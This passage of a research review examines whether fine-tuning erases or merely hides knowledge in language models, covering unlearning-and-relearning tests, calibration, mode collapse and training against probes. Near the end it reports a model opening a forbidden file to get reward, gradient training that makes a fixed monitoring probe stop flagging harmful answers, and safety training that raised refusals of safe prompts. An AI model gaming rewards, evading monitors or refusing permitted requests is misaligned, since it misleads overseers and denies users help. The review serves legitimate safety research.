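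The starting model was right 57.3% of the time, with an average confidence of 96.3%. Its calibration was so poor that it could hardly get worse, so Sumit and colleagues first corrected it with a temperature of about 10.5. When they applied the same temperature after the fifth round, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. Accuracy had barely changed, at 56.7%, and AUROC had fallen from 0.711 to 0.704, a difference within the range of chance.

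However, the paper's title is a little too reassuring, because a stable AUROC can hide a loss in one part of the ranking. Among the fifth of questions on which the model was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%, so someone who acts only on the model's surest answers would be wrong 50% more often. A strictly increasing rescaling couldn't repair this, because it would leave the same questions in the top fifth.

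The starting model gave its chosen option a probability of at least 0.999999 on 283 of the 600 questions. Rounding would have made many of these probabilities equal, and any method that lowered the model's confidence would then have seemed to improve its ranking. Sumit and colleagues avoided this by storing exact logarithms of the probabilities.

They traced most of the sharpening to training the model twice on each of its answers. Preference fine-tuning instead sharpens probabilities through a reward, so the figures may not apply to it.

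### Low calibration error without a ranking

*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in which confidences were well calibrated but did not usefully rank the answers. Llama-3.2-3B stated a confidence for each of 2,000 answers. Platt scaling cut the calibration error from 0.170 to 0.021, but it left all the confidences between 0.56 and 0.61, close to the model's overall accuracy of 57.6%. The AUROC was 0.481, slightly worse than guessing.

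Hedna and colleagues say that the scaling destroyed information, but the AUROC was only 0.510 before it, and a single increasing rescaling couldn't have lowered that. However, they fitted the scaling separately on five overlapping parts of the data, and combining the results can change the order slightly. A negative value of a would reverse the order.

Even the figure of 0.510 understates the information in the stated confidences, because pooling the four sets of questions made opposite patterns cancel out. On three of the sets, the AUROC was between 0.565 and 0.601. On the fourth, about common misconceptions, it was 0.301, so the model was usually more confident when it was wrong. A reader who knew which questions came from the fourth set could reverse the confidences on them and get an AUROC of about 0.70 for that set.

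The same model did much better when Hedna and colleagues asked it whether its answer was correct and read off the probability of "True". The AUROC was 0.673, or 0.694 when they compared that probability with the ones for alternative answers. The written confidence had therefore left out information that the model could still supply when asked a different question. They didn't test the base model, so this doesn't show that fine-tuning caused the gap.

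*BAS* (2026) reports a similar contrast in larger models. On a set of hard factual questions, recalibration typically cut calibration error from 60–90% to a few percent. But a score for decision quality rose only to about zero, for instance from −2.97 to 0.02 for Llama-3.3-70B. If doing nothing earns zero, as is usual for such scores, the corrected confidences no longer led to bad decisions but rarely led to good ones.

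### What confidence reveals about hidden states

Much of the overconfidence in these experiments looks like rescaling. A single temperature corrected most of it in Anthropic's RLHF model, and neither GRPO nor repeated self-training changed the overall AUROC by more than 0.01. The clearest loss of information in the reported probabilities is among the self-trained model's most confident answers. DPO may also have lost information on maths problems, and written confidences can lose much more than the probabilities behind them. None of these experiments measured AUROC for a base model and its safety-tuned version on the same answers, which would be the most direct test. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked developers' reports for nine recent models and found no calibration results in any of them.

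A model's confidence, like its text, is a garbling of its hidden states. If its confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones after fine-tuning, its hidden states must contain at least that much information about which answers are right. They could still have lost other information that never affected the confidence. If the confidence stops separating the answers, the hidden states may still do so, as they did in the bluffing models. Similarly, *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that language models trained to describe other models' hidden states had a signal of uncertainty in their own hidden states that their confidence didn't show.

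Confidence also measures how well a model recognises its own mistakes, which is different from how much it knows about the world. A model that forgot half of its facts would still have a perfect AUROC if it was less confident in every wrong answer than in any right one, while a model that made only a few errors would score 0.5 if it was as confident in them as in its correct answers.

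## Retraining a model to bring knowledge back

Retraining a model can reveal knowledge that no question brings out. If a model states a fact again after brief training on material that couldn't have supplied it, the weights must have held the fact all along. For example, honesty training brought back many of Qwen3's censored facts.

Most research of this kind concerns unlearning, which is training intended to remove particular knowledge from a model. That makes it a hard test of whether knowledge survives training, since safety fine-tuning would mostly remove knowledge by accident.

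### Relearning and revealing

A fact can reappear after retraining because the model still had it or because the retraining taught it again. Many early tests retrained a model on the forgotten facts themselves and measured how quickly the facts came back. That speed is hard to interpret without knowing how quickly a model that had never known the facts would learn them. Some unlearning methods also slow down later training on purpose, which makes speed a poor guide to whether the model kept the facts.

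Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided the problem by testing the model only on facts that the retraining left out. They began with a definition. If the World Health Organization had started in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after successful unlearning should look no different, apart from random variation in training. In symbols,

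I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where Y is the true answer, θ the weights before unlearning, U the unlearning process and I mutual information. Here the weights are again the signal and the fact is the state.

The test requires independent facts, meaning that knowing all but one of them doesn't help anyone guess the last. Researchers make the model unlearn all the facts, retrain it on four fifths of them, and ask it about the remaining fifth.

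An invented example shows how much such a test can establish. Suppose a model answers 1,000 independent yes/no questions, and each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. An accuracy of a then means that the answers carry at least 1 − H(a) bits per question, where

H(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a).

| Stage | Accuracy | Bits per question | Bits in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 90% | 0.531 | 531 |
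| After unlearning | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| After retraining on other facts | 85% | 0.390 | 390 |

The retraining data contained nothing about these 1,000 facts, and retraining can't create information about them, so the unlearned weights must have held the 390 bits even though the model's answers before retraining contained none. Getting 850 of the 1,000 right is about 22 standard deviations above what guessing would give, which is too far to attribute to luck.

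Retraining restored accuracy to 94% of its original level, but restored only 73% of the information. The missing 141 bits may be permanently lost, or other training might bring them back.

Real facts are rarely fully independent of each other, so the test also needs a control model that never learned them. If the control reached 60% after the same retraining, shared clues or better test-taking could account for about 29 of the 390 bits.

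### Unlearned facts that came back

Deeb and Roger used Llama 3 8B and four sets of multiple-choice questions. One was about the years of twentieth-century events. Another came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, which they grouped into subjects with little in common. A third came from WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge that could help someone build biological or cyber weapons. The last was about the birth years of invented people, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning.

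The experiments tested three unlearning methods. Gradient difference raises the model's error on the unwanted facts while training it normally on other text. RMU disturbs the hidden states that unwanted text produces and is meant to preserve the others. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. The main comparison allowed accuracy on knowledge the model was supposed to keep to fall by at most 5%.

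For all three sets of facts from pre-training, retraining brought the unlearned models' accuracy on the withheld questions back to at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same retraining. Retraining the original model too was sensible, because practice with the question format can raise any model's score.

The 88% recovery rate still overstates how much knowledge was recovered, because guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy. If the original model scored 65%, a model that only guessed would have a recovery rate of 38%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of 57%, which is about 80% of the original margin above guessing.

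For the invented birthdays, the recovery rate was again high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods. A control model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so those two methods had come close to removing them. Deeb and Roger suspected that fine-tuning stores facts superficially, which would make them easier to remove than facts from pre-training. If so, tests that use invented facts taught by fine-tuning will overstate how well an unlearning method works.

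Later results make this difference look less dependable. Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, ran the same kind of test on the birthdays. Gradient ascent, which only raises the error on unwanted facts, cut accuracy to 23.5%, but retraining brought it back to 87.2%. Gradient difference left accuracy at 64.9%, and retraining raised it to 80.2%. How easily a fact disappears seems to depend on the details of the unlearning as well as on when the model learned it.

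Deeb and Roger also checked that their test can detect knowledge that is certainly still in the model. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it was 98% accurate. They then trained it to unlearn them by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35%, and retraining on some of the birthdays raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

The results for WMDP need more caution. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. Retraining could teach a model this trick without restoring any knowledge of biology. The results for the years of historical events are better evidence, because the trick wouldn't help there.

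Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, retrained models on general web text instead of related facts. They tested RMU and LLMU. LLMU is a form of gradient ascent that tries to preserve the model's behaviour on other text. The table gives Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy in percent.

| Questions | Method | Original | After unlearning | After web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
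| General biology | LLMU | 69.6 | 11.7 | 71.3 |
| General biology | RMU | 69.6 | 13.6 | 69.5 |
| WMDP biology | LLMU | 71.0 | 3.0 | 72.7 |
| WMDP biology | RMU | 71.0 | 10.8 | 72.0 |
| WMDP cyber | LLMU | 46.6 | 1.0 | 47.1 |
| WMDP cyber | RMU | 46.6 | 6.0 | 46.8 |

The unlearned models scored below the 25% expected from guessing because they often gave no usable answer. When the LLMU model answered a WMDP biology question, it was right 59% of the time, so some of its knowledge was visible before retraining. Retraining fully restored the RMU model's accuracy, even though it had previously been right only 30% of the time when it answered, little better than guessing.

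Web text includes some biology, so this design is less strict than one that keeps the tested facts out of the retraining data. But brief training on miscellaneous web pages is unlikely to teach a model almost exactly as much specialised biology as it had just lost.

### What newer methods achieve

Both studies are from 2024, but many unlearning methods still behave as they described. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), retraining a small Llama model on a tenth of the forgotten facts raised its accuracy on the rest from 0% to more than 60% in the worst case. The best recent methods are much better at preventing this recovery.

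*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) offers an explanation for the earlier failures. A model can stop saying that Paris is the capital of France because it has lost that fact or because it has lost the general concept of a capital. Ordinary unlearning of the sentence about Paris weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as much as it weakened the Paris sentence itself. Retraining on almost any fact about capitals would repair the shared concept, and the model would again be able to say that Paris is the capital of France. CIR therefore removes the parts of each unlearning update that are common to many other texts and applies only the rest.

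Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, added a second filter, MCU, which keeps the training objective itself away from the directions in which hidden states vary most. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Deeb and Roger's design, and added CIR and MCU to a method that disrupts the output of the layers thought to store facts. "Accuracy" here is the average probability the model gave to the right option, in percent, and guessing gives 25.

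| Method | WMDP biology: unlearned | WMDP biology: retrained | WMDP cyber: unlearned | WMDP cyber: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 29.0 | 69.0 | 25.1 | 57.0 |
| NPO | 25.9 | 66.7 | 23.9 | 57.1 |
| RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| With CIR | 22.1 | 29.7 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| With CIR and MCU | 22.8 | 26.4 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

The original model scored 64.0 on biology and 57.6 on cyber. Combining CIR and MCU cut accuracy on the years of historical events from 68.4 to 25.9, and retraining raised it only to 30.9. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 65.1 to 64.5 after the biology unlearning.

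Guo and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. They put the layers that seemed to hold the most unwanted knowledge back into the original model and unlearned them there, so that changes in other layers couldn't hide what remained. Accuracy on the historical years fell from 63.2% to 25.9%, then rose to 36.0% after retraining. With RMU, retraining raised it to 68.3%. If the four options are equally likely beforehand, the accuracies after retraining correspond to at least 0.04 and 0.60 bits of information per question, so the difference in information is proportionally far larger than the difference in accuracy.

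A low score after retraining doesn't prove that the fact is gone, since another method might still recover it. Xiao and colleagues predict that retraining for t steps reverses a share of roughly 1 − e^(−cσ²t) of the change along a given direction, where σ² is how much the hidden states vary along that direction and c is a constant. Their method makes its changes along directions where σ² is small, which retraining reverses most slowly. Deeb and Roger had warned that a method could pass their test with the facts still in the weights if it hid each fact in a separate part of the model, and the new methods may have done something like that.

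The test sets are also small. Xiao and colleagues withheld a fifth of their 144 biology questions, or about 29, so a difference of two or three points between methods means little.

### What absence looks like

O'Brien and colleagues produced models that had not been taught about hazardous biology. They removed documents containing several terms associated with the subject from the training text, then trained networks with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the rest. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the pre-training documents. A model trained on the unfiltered text answered about half of the WMDP biology questions correctly.

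The filtered models scored low, and their scores stayed low through 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had missed. Training on unrelated encyclopedia text didn't change their scores. The same encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's hidden states on hazardous text after pre-training. Doshi and Stickland's experiment lacked this control, which shows that unrelated text can uncover hidden biology knowledge but didn't teach it to models that had none.

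Even these models often scored higher after training on biology documents with deliberately false content, which shouldn't teach the right answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false documents helped the models exploit clues in the questions. The filtered models could also answer well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer, as one would expect if the facts were missing only from the weights.

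A filtered model only approximates a model that has forgotten. The filter also removes harmless text on neighbouring subjects, which would have helped the model learn the missing facts later. A model that had lost only the hazardous facts would still have that background knowledge, so it might relearn the facts faster even if no trace of them remained.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, separated what a model writes from what its weights contain. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then used distillation, which means training one model to copy another's output probabilities, to make the bilingual model imitate the English-only model on text in both languages until the two almost agreed. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to copy the same outputs.

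All three models now treated Korean nearly the same way. But when the researchers trained them on Korean, the formerly bilingual model picked it up quickly, while the copy that started from random weights learned about as slowly as the model that had never seen Korean. The formerly bilingual model's weights had kept something that its outputs no longer showed. This could include general features useful for learning Korean as well as knowledge of Korean itself, because a language isn't a list of independent facts.

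Distillation also helped after ordinary unlearning. New models distilled from unlearned models relearned the unwanted material far more slowly than the unlearned models themselves, in some cases almost as slowly as models trained on data with that material filtered out. A variant that partly damages the old weights instead of starting afresh matched the robustness of filtering with 60–80% of the computation. With a larger pre-trained model, Gemma-2-2B, this variant lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average.

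Researchers could run a similar comparison on safety fine-tuning by distilling a safety-tuned model into a fresh network, then retraining both on some of the suppressed facts. If the original recovered the rest and the copy didn't, the original's weights must have held information that distillation didn't transfer. A copy that recovered them would be harder to interpret, because it might have learned them from the original's output probabilities, which can carry a fact that sampled answers almost never state.

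### From deliberate removal to preference fine-tuning

If training designed to delete a fact usually leaves it in the weights, training that merely rewards better answers ought to leave it there too. One of the unlearning methods in the table above, negative preference optimization (NPO), is itself adapted from a preference fine-tuning method, DPO. It treats the unwanted text as the rejected answer and uses no preferred answer. NPO lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 64.0 to 25.9, but retraining on other questions raised it to 66.7, so NPO had hidden the knowledge almost without loss.

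*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compares unlearning methods, including DPO, which is also used to train refusals. Among methods of its type, DPO held up best when the model was retrained on unrelated tasks, but it wasn't consistently the best when the retraining covered the subject the model had been trained to forget. A test like Doshi and Stickland's, which used only unrelated text, could therefore miss knowledge that DPO had suppressed.

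This argument may not cover everything preference fine-tuning does. Unlearning experiments are short, and researchers usually stop them once quiz scores fall close to chance or general performance slips. Developers train for much longer. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning the open Olmo3 models used 45 billion tokens in all. Over that much training, a model could gradually lose a rare fact that no example mentions, even if nobody meant to remove it. Experiments on targeted facts provide little evidence about this kind of loss.

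Sondej and Yang also found that retraining reversed only the forgetting that happened after general performance had worsened by 0.1%. Preference fine-tuning often leaves general performance intact, so in principle it could remove facts in a way that retraining wouldn't reverse. But when they stopped ordinary unlearning methods at the same 0.1% limit, accuracy on the unwanted facts had dropped by at most one percentage point. Durable removal seems to require updates filtered for that purpose, which preference fine-tuning doesn't use.

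The argument is therefore strongest for facts that preference fine-tuning discourages a model from stating, and weaker for facts it neglects. None of these studies ran Deeb and Roger's test on both a developer's safety-tuned model and its base model. The nearest results come from training Qwen3 to be honest and from restoring "I don't know" answers, which concern a behaviour more than a set of facts.

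### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The superficial alignment hypothesis, a broader claim about fine-tuning from 2023, is that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training", and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. Its supporters pointed out that 1,000 examples can turn a base model into a good assistant, that changing a small fraction of the weights can be enough, and that a well-written prompt sometimes works without any training. Critics replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving with far more training, and that nobody had precisely defined "knowledge".

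Vergara-Browne and colleagues restated the hypothesis in terms of program length. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ.

The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, all of which count towards its length. The hypothesis is that access to a pre-trained model makes a short program enough for many difficult tasks.

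Deeb and Roger could rule out that retraining had taught the model the tested facts, because their retraining data were independent of those facts. We can also rule out new teaching when the program used to adapt a model is too short to contain what the model then shows. On a test of school mathematics, the pre-trained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. That few bytes can't hold much arithmetic and English, which means nearly all of the ability must have come from the model's weights.

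The developers' fine-tuning made the necessary programs much shorter still. For the pre-trained Olmo3-7B, reaching the researchers' best score took a program of about 5 million bits (0.6 megabytes) in mathematics and 25 million bits (3 megabytes) in instruction following. For the three-billion-weight SmolLM3, the best mathematics score took about 6 gigabytes. After fine-tuning, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the scores. Vergara-Browne and colleagues summarize the change as a fall from megabytes or gigabytes to less than a kilobyte.

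We would expect such a fall if fine-tuning mostly made existing abilities easier to reach, but the fall doesn't prove that it did. The developers' fine-tuning data included training material for both tasks, so fine-tuning may have taught some of the skill. The 6-gigabyte program is also about as large as SmolLM3 itself, so it could contain a great deal that wasn't in the original weights. Because nobody can compute the shortest possible program, every figure is only an upper limit. The results for short programs on pre-trained models are better evidence for the hypothesis.

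Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tested how much a shallow change can do. They took Llama 2 base models and trained only the final layer, which turns the last hidden state into word probabilities, to imitate the chat versions.

| Measure | 7B: base | 7B: final layer only | 7B: chat | 13B: base | 13B: final layer only | 13B: chat |
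|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Harmful answers | 66% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| School mathematics | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| Truthful and informative answers | 34% | 66% | 68% | 23% | 55% | 71% |

The new final layer reproduced all of the improvement in safety and toxicity, but on average only 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain in truthfulness. For a given text, the modified model computes exactly the same hidden states as the base model, so its safety training changed its output without garbling anything inside it. The real chat models, however, had changes in every layer. The experiment therefore shows that safe behaviour doesn't require internal changes, but it doesn't show what the internal changes in the chat models did.

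Chen and colleagues attribute the gap in mathematics and truthfulness to deeper abilities to reason and use context. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that a change can be small without being confined to the last layer. In their tests, adapting only that layer produced neither short programs nor high scores. Their objection weakens the claim that the remaining gains must be deep, but it doesn't affect the finding about safety.

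Both studies measured what fine-tuning adds, but program length could also help measure what it removes. Researchers could look for short programs that make a safety-tuned model state a large set of facts that its base model knows. If a program much shorter than any list of the answers succeeded, most of those facts would have to be in the safety-tuned weights. If the shortest working program they found was as long as such a list, the facts might be gone, or the researchers might have missed a shorter program.

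## Evidence of real loss

After preference fine-tuning, a model often gives much the same answer every time someone repeats a question. When Slocum and colleagues asked a model trained with DPO for two-sentence stories about a doctor, the doctor frequently had the same name. Losing variety can mean losing information. If a model's answers to a disputed question varied as people's opinions do, someone could ask it a hundred times and learn how divided people are, but they couldn't learn this from a model that always gives the majority's answer.

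### How a majority becomes near-unanimous

Much of this loss is built into the goal of preference fine-tuning. In the ideal case, the gap in reward between two answers, divided by the strength β of the KL penalty, sets how far training shifts their odds. If people prefer one answer with probability p, a reward model that reproduces this preference gives it a lead of log[p/(1 − p)], and training multiplies its odds by

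[p / (1 − p)]^(1/β).

For typical values of β, this raises people's odds to a power between 10 and 100. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income, and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If the starting model gives all four answers equal probability and β is 0.1, the ideal model gives the minimum wage as its answer 99.996% of the time, and education and training about once in 25,000 answers.

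Some of this narrowing is useful. In the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used for training, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement was probably noise. Amplifying the majority preference helps filter out that noise, as taking a vote would.

The formula also suggests that applying temperature scaling to complete answers would reduce the sharpening and restore variety without changing which answers rank highest. A chatbot's temperature setting isn't equivalent, because it works on one token at a time. At a temperature of 1.4, the DPO model's stories became more varied, but many contained strings that weren't words. Slocum and colleagues trained a model with separate controls for variety and for closeness to the starting model, and it wrote more varied stories with much less damage. Their method prevents the loss of variety, so its success can't show whether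 the DPO model still had it.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) analyses the same ideal result for rewards in general. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equal probability. With β at 0.001, which the paper describes as common, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer about 10^43 times as likely as the other.

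They also considered tasks such as mathematics, where every right answer earns the same reward. Training then leaves the ratio between two right answers unchanged. Suppose a starting model gives a common right answer 30% of the time, an unusual right answer 2% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. If training eliminates the wrong answers, the right ones end up at about 94% and 6%. The unusual answer is now about three times as frequent as before, and no information about the two right answers has been lost, even though the model seems to have collapsed onto one answer.

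Training may do worse than its ideal result on the way there. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the pursuit of average reward itself. Let p_i be the probability of answer i, and a_i the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. In an idealized model of training without a penalty,

d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j.

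If two answers are equally good and better than average, their advantages a_i and a_j are equal and positive, so the more common answer's lead in probability grows. In one experiment, a network trained with GRPO on a grid with four equally rewarded regions put most of its probability on one of them. Dividing each reward by how often that outcome occurred let the network keep all four.

Sinha, Elango and Liu say their equation also holds with a KL penalty, but the penalty adds a term that pulls the ratio back towards its starting value when two rewards are equal. Their argument therefore applies best to training with little or no penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* had already criticized such training for the same tendency to collapse.

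Real models lose variety at different stages of training. *Where Does Output Diversity Collapse in Post-Training?* (Karouzos et al., 2026) found the largest drop during supervised fine-tuning in some model families and during DPO in others, according to a summary by Skobelev, Fithian and Han in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026). Skobelev and colleagues also cite work by Kirk and colleagues, who found that RLHF made summaries less varied but did not meaningfully change variety in instruction following.

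### Asking for the opposing view

A model that gives one view by default may still be able to give another on request. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether fine-tuning removes that ability too. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable actions, one for each side of a cultural value such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of six values, they fine-tuned two copies of a model, one to favour each side. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, as well as DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama-3.1.

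During training, they gave the models new dilemmas in three ways:

- a neutral question about what to do
- the same question with a written instruction to follow one side's principle, such as putting personal choice first
- a recognition question, which asked which of the two actions expresses that principle

In the instruction and recognition tests, Dierking and colleagues counted a dilemma as a success only if the model was right for both sides. They also averaged the results over both orders of the actions.

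With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all neutral questions, as intended. But as training continued, they also got worse at following the opposing principle when told to, and at recognizing which action expressed it. By the end, Llama-3.1 succeeded on almost none of the new dilemmas in either test. The decline extended to dilemmas about work and family life, which Dierking and colleagues had left out of the training. With RLHF and DPO, a weaker KL penalty made the decline worse.

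Dierking and colleagues distinguished a model that can't identify the opposing action from one that won't choose it. Recognition also failed on most of the dilemmas where the instruction failed, so they concluded that inability explains most of the loss and refusal only a little.

However, the low recognition scores suggest a less drastic loss than ignorance. A model that guessed independently for each side would get both right a quarter of the time. A score near zero means that the model nearly always preferred the same action regardless of the principle in the question, presumably the action it had learned to favour. To do that so consistently, it must still be able to tell the two actions apart, but it seems to have stopped using the part of the prompt that specifies which one the user wants.

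Other results also suggest that the opposing view survived for some time. Some models that no longer chose the opposing action from a list could still argue for it in their own words, although more training weakened this ability too. Dierking and colleagues then trained the final Llama-3.1 models on recognition questions with correct answers for both sides. After a few updates, the models succeeded on more than 90% of new dilemmas in both the recognition and instruction tests and mostly kept their trained default.

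The recognition and instruction prompts had similar wording, so some of the gain may come from practice with that kind of prompt. Dierking and colleagues steered the models only with written instructions. Worked examples in the prompt might have recovered more without retraining, as they did for trivia that a model seemed to have forgotten after medical fine-tuning.

The training was also deliberately one-sided. Every example in the main runs favoured the same side, whereas developers combine many goals and many people's judgements. But the problem may also occur with less extreme training. Dierking and colleagues cite Sorensen and colleagues' finding that released instruction-tuned models are harder to steer than their base models across a broad range of tasks.

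### Restored variety or new variety

Skobelev and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can correct repetition as well as cause it. They asked four instruction-tuned models to answer questions from three large opinion surveys as members of particular demographic groups. For each group, they divided how often two of a model's answers matched by how often two real members gave the same answer. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as the people's, and a ratio of 2 means the model effectively chooses among half as many answers.

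Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned all four models on real respondents' answers. Three of the models started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With more than about 3,000 examples, every model's typical ratio was within 10% of 1 on every survey. Training on fewer examples didn't always help. The fourth model, Qwen3.5-2B, started closest to the human level, but its ratio rose to 2.22 on one survey before falling back toward 1.

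The experiment shows that a repetitive model can become varied again, but not that it had kept the variety all along. The training examples came from the population the model had to imitate, so they could have taught it the spread of opinion from scratch. Skobelev and colleagues also checked the result against respondents whose answers they had left out of training. But new respondents will answer much as the earlier ones did, so that check can't show whether the model recovered the variety or learned it from the examples.

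The ratio also measures only how concentrated the answers are. If 70% of people say yes and 30% say no, two people picked at random agree 58% of the time. A model that says yes 30% of the time and no 70% of the time has the same figure, though its more common answer is the opposite of theirs. Skobelev and colleagues compared the models with people, not with the base models they were tuned from, so the starting ratios don't show that fine-tuning caused the repetition. On programming tasks, two of the same four models were more varied than human programmers before any further training.

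The recognition training of Dierking and colleagues is better evidence that old information survived. Its examples gave the right answers to dilemmas that weren't in the test. This resembles the retraining tests for unlearned facts, but the dilemmas aren't independent, since one principle covers many of them. The training could therefore have taught the models how to apply the principles. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a few updates can't teach a network what collectivism means in family life. A control model that had never understood such principles would help show how much the training added.

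### Forgetting, refusal and the alignment tax

A drop in test scores after fine-tuning could mean that a model has forgotten facts or lost skills. The clearest comparisons test the same model immediately before and after safety training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) includes such a comparison for DPO. The starting model, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, could already follow instructions but had not been trained to refuse harmful ones. The safety training used 750 pairs of harmful and harmless answers.

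Afterwards, accuracy on the MMLU exam questions had fallen from 56% to 53%, and on school mathematics from 39% to 36%. The instruction-following score had risen from 45% to 46%. Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so the model lost about a tenth of its margin over guessing. In the same experiment with a Llama model whose refusals had been removed, MMLU accuracy fell by only one percentage point.

Harder training would probably cause larger losses than these figures show. The researchers saved many versions of each model and reported the least harmful one that kept at least 95% of the original's average score, which excluded any version with a large loss. They also did not try to recover the missing answers with different prompts or retraining, so the small drops could reflect forgotten facts, a change in how the model answers, or chance.

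The averages could also hide the loss of many rare facts, and 750 pairs amount to far less training than developers carry out.

Refusals can look like lost ability if a test counts them as wrong answers. If a model could answer 60% of a quiz correctly but refuses a tenth of the questions at random, its score falls to 54% without any loss of knowledge.

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral and Llama models with a reward for harmless answers, and measured refusals separately from ability. The Mistral model answered 98% of a set of safe prompts before the training and 80% afterwards, while the Llama model fell from 98% to 86%. On standard tests of knowledge and skill, the two models scored 98% and 104% of their original averages, respectively. Most of what users lost was therefore the models' willingness to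 answer. However, the tests don't cover the refused prompts, so they can't show that the models still knew every answer they withheld.

A similar confusion arises when a model finds an easier way to get reward. Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to solve number puzzles in an environment that also contained a forbidden file with the target number. With ordinary GRPO, the share of attempts in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and the rate of honest solutions, defined as those in which the model hadn't opened the file, fell to zero. A model that always opens the file scores zero on this measure even if it could still solve every puzzle without help. Removing the file after training would have tested whether it could.

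Models also reportedly become less able to use information in their prompts. Dierking and colleagues cite research by Goyal and colleagues, who gave models text that contradicted facts the models had memorized. During instruction fine-tuning, the models relied on the text more at first, then less. The later decline is a loss of skill, and it may even give the memorized facts more influence than before.

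### Training on probe scores

Developers can also train a model on the scores a probe gives its hidden states, for instance to make harmful answers less likely. This seems a likely way to damage those states, because the training directly optimizes the measurement a monitor would use.

Training can use the score in two ways. One is to calculate how each weight affects the score through the hidden states and adjust the weights to lower it. Researchers call this letting gradients flow through the probe. The other is to use the score only as a reward, which makes low-scoring answers more probable but does not directly optimize the hidden states that the probe reads.

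*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* studies training models by passing gradients through a probe. When the researchers kept the probe fixed, the models still gave many harmful answers, but the probe soon stopped flagging them. When they updated the probe after every training step, harmful answers became much rarer. In a separate experiment on honesty, Qwen3-14B stayed honest under pressure 47% of the time before training and between 63% and 75% of the time afterwards, depending on the type of probe.

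The researchers then fitted new linear probes to the models trained with updated probes. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer on held-out examples. A "set of probes" is a group of 16 nonlinear probes used together during training.

| Model and property | Before | Trained on one linear probe | Trained on a set of probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
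| Qwen3, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

A linear reader could therefore still extract nearly all the information it could before. The models' text degraded more. On harmful requests, the selected models rarely refused openly, and a large share of their answers, particularly Mistral's, was disrupted text.

Fel and colleagues repeated the harmfulness experiment and added a comparison with training that used the score only as a reward. They also tested the original probe without refitting it. Their second experiment used the number puzzles, with a probe that detects attempts to open the forbidden file. The table gives AUROC for harmful answers and balanced accuracy for the forbidden file.

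| Probe | Harmful answers | Forbidden file |
|---|---|---|
| Original probe, before training | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Original probe, after training with gradients | 0.58–0.64 | 0.57 |
| Refitted linear probe, after training with gradients | 0.84–0.86 | 0.97–0.98 |
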